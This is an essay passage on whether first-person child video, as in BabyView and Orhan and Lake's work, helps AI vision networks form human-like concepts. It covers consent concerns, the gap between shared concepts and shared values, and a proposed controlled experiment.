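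Filming children raises problems of consent that better sampling can't solve. A toddler can't agree to appear in training data, and her parents can't know what developers will do with it when she is an adult. Siblings and visitors appear in the video too. Parents in BabyView can delete footage, but that doesn't remove its influence from a network already trained on it. The amount of footage also matters, since three years of one child's waking life come to about 12,000 hours, more than eight times the length of BabyView's second release. Developers may be able to avoid many of these problems by filming consenting adults, because Orhan and Lake found no clear advantage for children's video over adults'.

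Even a perfect match in concepts wouldn't give an AI system human values. A burglar, for example, understands what a locked door is as well as the owner does. Rane and colleagues claim only that shared concepts are a prerequisite for shared values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, argues that any single mechanism is unlikely to solve value alignment and that systems will probably need monitoring throughout their use. First-person video could at best help a household robot recognise deep water as people do. Whether the robot keeps a baby away from the water depends on what else its developers train it to do.

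### An experiment that would test the proposal

None of these studies varied only the first-person structure. The paired head and wall cameras described earlier would allow researchers to do so. They could train networks with the same design and objective on equal hours of:

- head-camera video in its original order
- single frames from that video, each repeated to fill a whole clip
- wall-camera video of the same moments, cropped to match.

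Orhan tested his video networks on photographs by repeating each photograph as the frames of a video. Doing the same here would let one network design learn from both still and moving images. All the networks could learn by filling in hidden patches, as long as the program hid the same patches in every repeated frame. Otherwise a network could copy a hidden patch from the next frame.

The researchers would then ask people to pick the odd one out among unfamiliar computer-generated objects, and compare their choices with the networks' choices before any fitting. If two networks each matched about 55% of 20,000 human choices, the standard error of the difference between them would be about half a percentage point. A two-point advantage would then be clear if it also held across several training runs.

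Next, they would train each network on growing numbers of human judgements and record how many it needed to reach a given level of agreement. This would show how useful first-person video is in practice. If a network trained on head-camera video needed 10,000 judgements where the others needed 100,000, the video would be worth collecting even if all the networks eventually did equally well. If they all needed the same number, developers would do better to spend the money on collecting more human judgements.

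The researchers could test whether human-like concepts help a system follow instructions as people intend. They could build each network into a system, give all the systems the same language training, and tell each one to put the cups on a shelf. It would choose from a table of unfamiliar vessels, including some that people find hard to classify. The systems whose odd-one-out choices best matched people's should also make the most human-like selections. If they didn't, closer agreement on pictures would be a poor guide to whether a system understands what people mean.
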